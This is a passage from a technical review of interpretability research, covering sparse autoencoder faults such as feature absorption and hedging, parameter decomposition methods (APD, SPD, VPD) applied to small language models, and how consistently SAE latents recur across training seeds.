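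Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the general direction or where the general latent is weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has by then moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

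### Mixed directions in narrow dictionaries

Absorption is worse in wide SAEs, but using a narrower one leads to a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that if an SAE has too few latents for the features in the data, a latent for one feature also picks up part of any correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

The S-words illustrate this too. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent. If its direction is $p$, it reconstructs four-fifths of the activations perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the rest, for an average error of 0.20. Tilting the direction towards $c$ adds a small error on the common cases but removes a larger one on the rare cases. The best direction is roughly $p + 0.24c$, with an average error of 0.15. In a toy experiment with the same proportions, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent's cosine with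 the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one, close to the 0.24 calculated here.

They call this mixing "feature hedging". It results from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption results from the pressure for sparsity. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging here. Because $c$ occurs only with $p$, including some of $c$ in the latent never makes it active on an extra word. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other.

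To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, that direction should move away from that part. They measured how much of the movement lay along the new latents and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, they added a single latent, which responded to CSS style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

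A wider SAE therefore has less hedging and more absorption, and the analyst cannot remove both faults by choosing the right width.

### Choosing the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some L0 settings give wrong latents, although researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparser and more accurate descriptions. They made artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with one latent per feature at different L0 settings. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. At 18, it still found many correct latents, along with mixed ones. At 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features.

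At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the correct features had an error of 4.88. An SAE that may use only five latents for eleven features reconstructs better when each latent mixes several features that tend to occur together. In a smaller test with five features, training moved away from the correct dictionary even when it started there. Better reconstruction at the same L0 is therefore not evidence that an SAE's latents are closer to the network's features.

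Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it indirectly. Latents that mix the same features should have similar directions, and in the artificial data the average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also detected known properties best when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, so many published latents would be mixtures of features.

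The figure of 200 is uncertain, however. For one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range above it. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found the best letter latents at lower values, with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 varied by letter and was lowest for rare letters such as Z. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different tests, so they do not directly contradict each other. But there may be no single correct L0, since at 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the setting was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

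### Designs that keep general latents whole

Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, were partly a response to absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on "she", "girl" and female names including "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

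Nesting penalizes such exceptions. In the example with $p$ and $c$, suppose the first latent also has to reconstruct every S-word alone. If it is inactive on $p + c$, the squared error there is 2, which averages 0.40 over all S-words. If it is active on all S-words with direction $p$, the average is 0.20. But the mixed direction $p + 0.24c$ lowers the average to 0.15, so the requirement that discourages absorption also encourages hedging. Chanin and colleagues criticize Matryoshka SAEs for this in their work on hedging, since the inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs.

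Matryoshka SAEs still had much lower absorption rates than ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, though they reconstructed activations slightly less well. *SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAE designs on eight measures, also ranks them best for absorption, although they reconstruct less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Their advantage often disappears above an L0 of 200, which is a problem if the right L0 is close to 200. They also need more computation because training evaluates several reconstructions.

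Poorer reconstruction may not matter much. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on large artificial datasets with known features. Matryoshka latents matched those features best, despite their poor reconstruction. SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose latents one after another, reconstructed best, but their latents matched the features poorly. This fits the finding that a correct dictionary can have a larger reconstruction error than an incorrect one. Matryoshka SAEs did less well at low L0, apparently because many of their latents were never active.

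Absorption makes the encoder of a general latent respond negatively to specific features, and hedging makes it respond positively, so the two effects could cancel if balanced. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE less weight. On artificial data, one weight gave almost perfect latents when three specific features were equally common, but no single weight worked for all three when their frequencies differed. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved three benchmark measures over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs and kept absorption low. One measure of how well latents separate concepts was better when the inner levels had more weight, and they could not explain why.

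In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build pairs of general and specific latents into the dictionary. The specific latent should be active only when the general one is, and the pair must also meet a condition on what it reconstructs. If the first constraint holds, the "starts with S" latent is active whenever the "short" latent is. They report that their SAEs learn such pairs much better than existing designs and remain competitive on several benchmarks. As with Matryoshka SAEs, though, the hierarchy comes from the SAE's design.

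### The probe as an outside standard

Feature absorption is consistent with an SAE's training objective, because it lets the SAE reconstruct the same activations with fewer active latents. Latent 6510 might even be an excellent detector of tokens that start with S and have no latent of their own. Not activating on "short" is an error only by a standard from outside the SAE.

The word "absorption" itself has no fixed direction. *HiPACE* (2026) uses it for the opposite replacement, in which one general latent, such as "fruit", takes the place of specific ones for apple, banana and pear. If $k$ specific concepts are active and each differs from the general one by a component of length $\alpha$, the general latent alone is cheaper when the sparsity weight $\lambda$ exceeds

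$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

The formula comes from counting latents. Using one instead of $k$ saves $\lambda(k-1)$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each of the $k$ concepts. With two concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the single latent gives the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Training can thus favour losing specific concepts, depending on a weight that the analyst chooses, and the loss alone cannot determine which concepts the dictionary should contain. Zhang and Wang (2026) make the related point in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that one must fix a set of concepts and a level of detail before checking whether each latent stands for one concept.

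In the first-letter task, the researchers chose the letters of the alphabet as the concepts and used probes to test whether a letter is present in an activation. But a working probe shows only that the letter can be read out. The network might store the identity of each word and look up its first letter separately, without any general feature for S. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as support for a weak claim about a feature, and require an intervention for stronger claims. The probes did work on words that were not in their training data, which is evidence against a purely word-by-word code, though weaker evidence if "short" was among the training words and "Short" among the test words.

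The ablations on "short" give better evidence. If later layers looked up the letter from the word's identity, removing the part of latent 1085 that is specific to "short" should have hurt the answer, unless other latents also carried that identity. Removing that part had no significant effect, but removing the whole latent, including the small part along the probe direction, had a large one. So the model does seem to use the general direction on "short", a word where the description "starts with S" is wrong about latent 6510.

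In an editing experiment, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and gave the latent for a random other letter its usual value. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter, so the general directions can determine the answer for many words. The edit changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since zeroing a letter latent does nothing if it is already inactive, but there could be other reasons.

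These tests all use prompts that ask for a first letter, so they do not show that Gemma uses the same direction when it writes alliterative verse or continues an ordinary sentence. The SAEBench version of the absorption measure is even weaker evidence about use, because it looks for latents that align with the probe and are active in place of the letter latents. The scores for Matryoshka SAEs on that benchmark therefore show that their latents agree better with the probes, but not how well those latents match what the network uses.

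First letters are also an unusually convenient case, because the model can output the answer in one token and everyone agrees on what it should be. For "Lily", a researcher would first have to show by intervention that the model treats the name like "she" and "girl" in some later computation. Without that evidence, the latent's failure to fire on "Lily" could be a flaw in the latent, or a sign that the concept "female words" comes from the person reading the examples rather than from the model.

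## Parameter components in a small language model

Training an ordinary SAE does not test what the model does with an activation, so Chanin and colleagues had to run separate ablations to find out whether Gemma uses the "starts with S" direction. Parameter decomposition includes ablations in its training and applies them to weights.

### The case for dividing weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that it is natural to look for a network's mechanisms in its weights, because training stores whatever the network learns there. They object that SAEs, which decompose activations instead, do not seem to find canonical units, leave reconstruction errors, and do not explain why feature directions are arranged as they are. A neuron-by-neuron account has no reconstruction error, but they consider it needlessly long and made of polysemantic parts.

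Bushnaq and colleagues also object to transcoders. A transcoder replaces a feed-forward layer with a much wider one, which can compute functions that the original layer cannot, so it may produce the right outputs through a different computation. If an analyst instead keeps some parts of the weights and drops others, the network always retains its original architecture.

To divide the weights, one can write all of them as a single long vector $\theta$ and look for parameter components $P_c$ of the same length:

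$$\theta = \sum_c P_c .$$

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in weight space implements this fact, even though the fact may involve neurons in several layers. Removing that vector should change the network's output only on text that requires the fact.

A decomposition is meant to meet three criteria. It should be faithful, meaning that the components add up to the network's weights, and minimal, meaning that few components are needed on any one input. Each component should also be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

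This sense of faithfulness assumes that mechanisms add up in weight space, although their effects need not add up. Suppose a decomposition splits a ReLU neuron's weight of 2 into 3 and −1. On an input of 1, the neuron outputs 2, but the two parts alone would output 3 and 0. An analyst therefore cannot predict what two components do together by adding up what each does alone. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that they have not yet explained how the parts interact at the nonlinearities. An exact sum doesn't support the assumption either, because a leftover term can always guarantee one, so the evidence has to come from removing components.

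### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up only the components with the largest estimates, runs the network with the resulting weights, and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's. A further penalty favours low-rank components. In a toy model of superposition like the pentagon, APD found one component for each feature. It also recovered the known mechanisms in two other toy models, one that computed more functions than it had neurons and one that spread its functions over several layers.

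APD takes a lot of memory and compute because every component has as many numbers as the whole network has weights. For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. APD also relies on gradients, which only estimate the effect of removing a component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both problems in June 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It divides each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so each subcomponent of a 768 by 768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers. SPD trains an auxiliary network, instead of using gradient estimates, to predict which subcomponents are necessary for a given input. It tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

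In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on a task that requires an induction head, and SPD recovered the expected two steps. It used one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix, but 11 for the second layer's value matrix. They suggest that this matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

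They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing a direction that was active only on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely. Training on so little text, however, hardly constrains most directions in the weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran an unmodified decomposition on two short prompts and found that removing its subcomponents badly damaged the model's performance on other text.

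### Causal importance and ablation masks

Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues abbreviate as VPD, builds on SPD. It represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents $U_cV_c^\top$ plus the leftover $\Delta$.

For every subcomponent at every position in a text, an auxiliary network outputs a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, wouldn't change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that it would. The auxiliary network is a transformer that takes all the model's activations as input, including those from later in the text. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the whole model it helps to divide. The causal importances therefore come from a much larger network, and only the ablations test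 them against the small model's behavior.

The importance sets a lower limit on the subcomponent's mask $m_c$, the factor by which training multiplies it:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

If $g_c$ is 0.4, the mask can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent always stays in full. The leftover $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0, so it has to be removable everywhere. Training replaces $W$ by

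$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta$$

and penalises the KL divergence between the original and the masked model's predictions. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same.

VPD chooses the values of $r_c$ both by drawing them at random, as SPD does, and by adjusting them through gradient ascent to maximize the divergence. Random masks were enough for toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues found several faults when they scaled the method up. A harmful combination that random draws rarely hit has little effect on the average loss, so VPD uses gradient ascent to search for such combinations.

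Without further pressure, the auxiliary network could call everything important. VPD therefore adds two penalties, which together are proportional to

$$\sum_c \Big[\, s_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) \Big], \qquad s_c = \sum_t g_{c,t}^{\,p} ,$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens in a batch. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $s_c$ closer to a plain count of the tokens that need the subcomponent.

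The first term rewards using few subcomponents per token. The second, the frequency penalty, is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that fit into a single rank-one matrix. Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each on 1,000 different tokens. The first term is 2,000 whether or not training splits the subcomponent in two. The second is about 10,970 for the single subcomponent and 9,970 for the pair, so splitting lowers the sum of the two terms by about 8%. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a more frequently used part has to be specified more precisely, but they chose this form largely because it worked.

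### The lookup table

Requiring that unimportant components be removable in any combination rules out a kind of decomposition that would otherwise look perfect. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as important only there. One more component, which counts as important nowhere, contains whatever is needed for all the components to sum to the model's weights.

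The problem appears even in a network with a single weight of 3, which triples its input. If the training data are 1, 2 and 4, the invented components are three copies of 3, one per input, and a leftover of $3 - 9 = -6$. For the input 2, the correct output is 6.

| What remains in the network | Total weight | Output on the input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the component for 2 | 3 | 6 |
| All three components and the leftover | 3 | 6 |
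| The components for 1 and 2 | 6 | 12 |
| The component for 2 and the leftover | −3 | −6 |

The components add up exactly to the network's parameters, only one is needed for each input, and the output is still right when all the unimportant components are removed together. The decomposition fails only when some, but not all, of them are removed. In the version that covers a whole training set, the components could be invented without looking inside the network, and they would be useless on new text.

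The stricter demand also lets separate explanations combine. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, keeping both sets should still give approximately the right output on both. The lookup table's components fail to combine this way, because keeping the components for 1 and 2 doubles both outputs.

### The 67-million-parameter model

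Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model they trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The model has 67 million parameters, of which 28 million lie outside the token embeddings. They decomposed the 24 matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers but not the embeddings.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average causal importance exceeded one millionth. Layer 1, which contains the previous-token behaviour, had only 848 of these, while layers 0 and 3 had about 3,500 each. On average, 205 subcomponents had nonzero causal importance at any one position, about 2% of those alive.

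How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which ones the analyst keeps. The table gives the loss on new text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token. The last column shows how far the original model was through its training, measured in computation, when it reached the same loss.

| What remains (always without $\Delta$) | Loss | Share of training compute |
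|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that $\Delta$ contains little of consequence, but it doesn't measure the effect of sparsity, because it is computed with every subcomponent. With only the 205 or so that matter at each position, the loss is 2.94, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. The original model was already this good after an eighth of its training, so the sparse description is missing most of what the model learned after that.

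Many subcomponents are easy to describe. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the value matrix is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another mostly on words for positions in time. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a test in which a language model is given several examples that activate a unit and has to identify one that does not. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

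### Edits to single subcomponents

A better check on these descriptions is to change a subcomponent and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in layer 2 that is active where the model completes emoticons such as ":)". They added the direction for the letter "o" to its output vector, and the model became more likely to write ":o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA, a standard way of training a small low-rank change to the weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task that seemed to depend on few subcomponents. The edit supports the description of this subcomponent but doesn't show that most others would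 be as easy to edit.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a more demanding test on a 12-layer model, though Sharkey also worked on VPD, so this is not independent confirmation. Their variant of the method decomposes only what the model needs for chosen texts, here "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". On all other text, $\Delta$ stays in place and supplies the rest of the network. In layer 9, they picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the output vectors within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions elsewhere hardly changed.

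Decompositions are not trained to survive such a swap, so the result is good evidence that these subcomponents connect each library to its abbreviation. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap only on these two pairs, so it is less likely that they selected lucky successes from many attempts. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

### Transcoders with the same training objective

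Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on the same four-layer model. A per-layer transcoder approximates one feed-forward layer, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four feed-forward layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD at every level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per module, active units per feed-forward layer, or active parameters.

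This comparison favours VPD, because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. The researchers therefore retrained the transcoders on the final output too. They also had to decide whether to feed each transcoder the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders trained in different ways.

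| Method and training | Evaluated as trained | Evaluated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors passed on |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors passed on | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2, on original activations |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19, replacing one layer | 0.56 to 0.99, replacing all four |
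| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three evaluations | |

With matched objectives, VPD is no longer the most accurate method. At a similar sparsity, a transcoder trained and evaluated on original activations reaches 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on the final output perform poorly as soon as their inputs change. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the layers.

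That explanation of the transcoders' failure is convincing. VPD's stability is harder to interpret, because its training already removes random amounts of random subcomponents from random subsets of the matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this includes conditions much like those in all three evaluations. VPD's advantage therefore comes partly from training on a wider range of conditions, though it was designed to do so.

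### Capacity and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that VPD avoids feature splitting, both in principle and in practice. Their argument in principle is similar to the one about the lookup table. If training replaced a mechanism with many specialised copies and marked only one as important at a time, partial ablation would leave the other copies partly active and make the output too large.

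To test this, they trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of slots, or about 19,000 to 156,000. The number of alive subcomponents, here meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (The earlier count of 9,972 used a different criterion.) Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is the strongest evidence for the claim, because it shows that the number of units VPD finds does not simply follow the number of slots.

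Other settings affect the number of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues report that a weak frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles, and that a weak importance penalty leaves too many active at once. SPD also split subcomponents when the importance penalty was too strong, though Bushnaq and colleagues attribute most of this splitting to a flaw in how SPD computed masks. An analyst using VPD therefore influences the number of subcomponents mainly through the penalty weights.

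The argument in principle also has a gap. Suppose that $p$ is the direction for base64 in general, and that $c_1$ and $c_2$ are directions for digits and letters within base64, all of length one and at right angles. The activation is $p + c_1$ on digits and $p + c_2$ on letters. Part of a weight matrix reads $p$ and writes $u$, so it does the same thing on all base64. One can write it as

$$u\,p^\top = u\,a^\top + u\,b^\top, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + c_1 - c_2), \quad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - c_1 + c_2) .$$

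On digits, $a\cdot(p + c_1) = 1$ and $b\cdot(p + c_1) = 0$, and on letters the values are swapped. The two pieces add up exactly to the single piece, each token needs only one of them, and removing any amount of the other changes nothing. The split therefore passes every ablation test, even though it lists as two operations what is only one in the network. It also has a lower frequency penalty than the single piece, because each half is active less often.

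The split loses its advantage if $c_1$ or $c_2$ often occurs without $p$. An activation of $c_1$ alone gives ½ through $a$ and −½ through $b$. The two contributions cancel, so both pieces become important on a token where the single piece would have been inactive. Splitting is therefore most advantageous for specific features that occur only together with a general one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". These splits do not require a large number of slots, so a decomposition could contain them at every capacity and still show a flat count. This argument does not establish whether trained decompositions contain them.

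A second test by Bushnaq and colleagues could detect such splits. It counts how many units in a smaller decomposition have more than one match in a larger one, where a match is a cosine above 0.5 between output vectors. Of the latents in the 4,000-latent per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the 32,000-latent one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents at half capacity had more than one match at four times capacity. Splits into $u\,a^\top$ and $u\,b^\top$ should raise the VPD figure, because both write along the same vector.

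But the 2.7% could mean either that VPD does not split its units or that it finds rather different units each time, since a subcomponent without any match cannot have several. VPD's units seldom match closely from one run to the next. Even between runs that differ only in their random seed, the average cosine with the closest output vector is 0.48, just under the threshold. (That average may cover more matrices than the 2.7% does, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Bushnaq and colleagues also describe the similarity between VPD runs of different sizes as low. They report results similar to the 2.7% for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which eases this concern a little. It would be more informative to give the share with several matches among subcomponents with at least one, or to look within a single decomposition for subcomponents that write the same vector on different tokens.

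### The strength of the adversary

Causal importance assumes that the unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination with little effect on the model's predictions. For the four-layer model, this assumption fails when one searches very hard for a harmful combination. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary adjust one set of masks for a batch of 128 texts and measured the divergence from the original model's predictions.

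| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks give a divergence of about 0.24, and guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than uniform guessing, although the adversary has altered only subcomponents that supposedly do not matter on the text in question.

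Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness should not be required. In a network with superposition, mechanisms not in use still add a little interference. Suppose 500 of them each add 0.01 to some value and another 500 each subtract 0.01. The contributions cancel, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of 5. That would not be a good reason to call all 1,000 mechanisms important.

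This explains why some failures are acceptable, but it probably doesn't explain why these are so large. The researchers made the adversary use the same masks for the whole batch so that it could not exploit the accidental noise of a single text. They suspect that much greater robustness is achievable, but admit that they have no satisfying answer to how much is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. That is reasonable for editing a model, but it means that whether a subcomponent counts as "unimportant" depends on what someone intends to do. Training against a stronger adversary would presumably lead to more subcomponents being marked as important.

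### Rank, text and redundancy

Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of how simple a computation is, and they describe the rank-one limit and the frequency penalty as proxies. The rank-one limit is a problem when a mechanism needs more than one dimension. In a toy model that Vigouroux and Sharkey discuss, one matrix passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged. Parameter decomposition represents this matrix as two subcomponents that are always active. As with the $e$ and $u$ bases, many other pairs would represent it equally well, and Vigouroux and Sharkey accept that the individual subcomponents are then meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues try to reassemble such pieces by clustering them, but rarely use the clusters in their analyses.

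The choice of text also affects the units. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model for the numpy and pandas prompts alone, they found 77 subcomponents. In the decomposition based on general text, the same two prompts activate at least 1,708. One reason is that two subcomponents can merge if they are always active together and at constant strengths, which is common on two short prompts, while broader text separates them. An analyst can therefore get finer units by adding text, much as a larger dictionary gives finer SAE latents.

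For a broader target, CSS stylesheets, the method returned 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone predicted CSS fairly well but failed on English and other programming languages. Many of the 1,638 are also active outside CSS.

Minimality can also hide parts of the network. If two mechanisms are each enough for a confident next-token prediction, adding or removing one while the other is present hardly changes the output, because the softmax is already close to its limit. The penalty is then lower when only one of them is marked as important. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with such a duplicate by randomly dropping one of two attention layers during training, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, and note that nobody has yet addressed it for full decompositions. Deleting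 every subcomponent listed for a fact might therefore not stop the model from producing that fact.

### Tests on larger models

According to Shi and colleagues, demonstrations of parameter decomposition reach about 100 million parameters, 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models with public SAEs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on larger models and got poor results. They decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B, and compared VPD with their own method.

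In a test of components found in Gemma, a language model had to pick which of five examples did not belong to a component. It was right 20% of the time for VPD's components, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for the new method's. VPD's components were also active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the new method. The researchers attribute VPD's results to the distance between the matrix and the final output, because VPD's training signal has to pass through all the layers in between. Adding a loss at the matrix's own output improved VPD, which fits that explanation.

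The developers of a rival method ran this test, and VPD needs careful tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues advise using no more than about twice as many slots as the number of subcomponents that training ends up using. Cao and colleagues used 36,864 slots for a single Gemma matrix, nearly as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used for 24 matrices. A chance-level score suggests that this run failed, but a better-tuned one might succeed.

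The new method also drops some of VPD's requirements. Cao and colleagues learn an SAE-like dictionary of activations and let each latent switch one rank-one weight component on or off. The components have to reproduce the matrix's output on real text but need not add up to the matrix, and training does not test partial ablations. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to describe than VPD's on Gemma, but the training no longer rules out solutions like the lookup table, where the collection is wrong even though each component is clear. Testing for this would require decomposing the same matrix with both methods and switching on some of the components that each method marks as inactive.

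## Repeated runs and random networks as tests

SAE latents, like VPD's subcomponents, change when an analyst repeats the decomposition with another seed, but researchers disagree about how much. The network stays the same between runs, unlike in the comparison of neurons across separately trained GPT-2 models, so any difference between two runs must come from the method.

### How many latents recur

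Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

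Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be unmatched. So some latents recur reliably and others hardly ever do.

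Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched latents orphans, and many are easy to describe. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well where it was active, scoring 0.87 out of 1, but its nearest available partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Recurring latents have better descriptions on average, but a good description does not show that a latent will recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE latents are a useful way to divide activations, not a universal list of what the model uses.

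Earlier results had suggested more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, which also changed the sample of text. According to Paulo and Belrose, previous work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred, but that work used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. In their own tests, overlap fell when they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training.

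Every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Latents from different Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore match better than latents from independent runs would.

### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should report it routinely. Their measure also uses the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ between two dictionaries of $n$ decoder directions, but it averages the similarities instead of counting those above a threshold:

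$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the average was about 0.80.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Pythia 160M | Output of a feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
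| Result | 42% of latents shared | Average similarity of 0.80 |

The average similarity can differ from the share of latents that recur. For example, if 70% of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but only 70% of pairs would be above 0.7. Song and colleagues also give the distribution for one pair of runs, in which 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how alike the descriptions in each pair were, and the average was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

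The choice of measure does not explain the whole gap, however. In Paulo and Belrose's data, latents averaged 0.72 when the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they did not, so the average over all latents must be below 0.72. Their dictionary was twice as wide, which lowers overlap, but it was also trained on far more text, which should have raised overlap.

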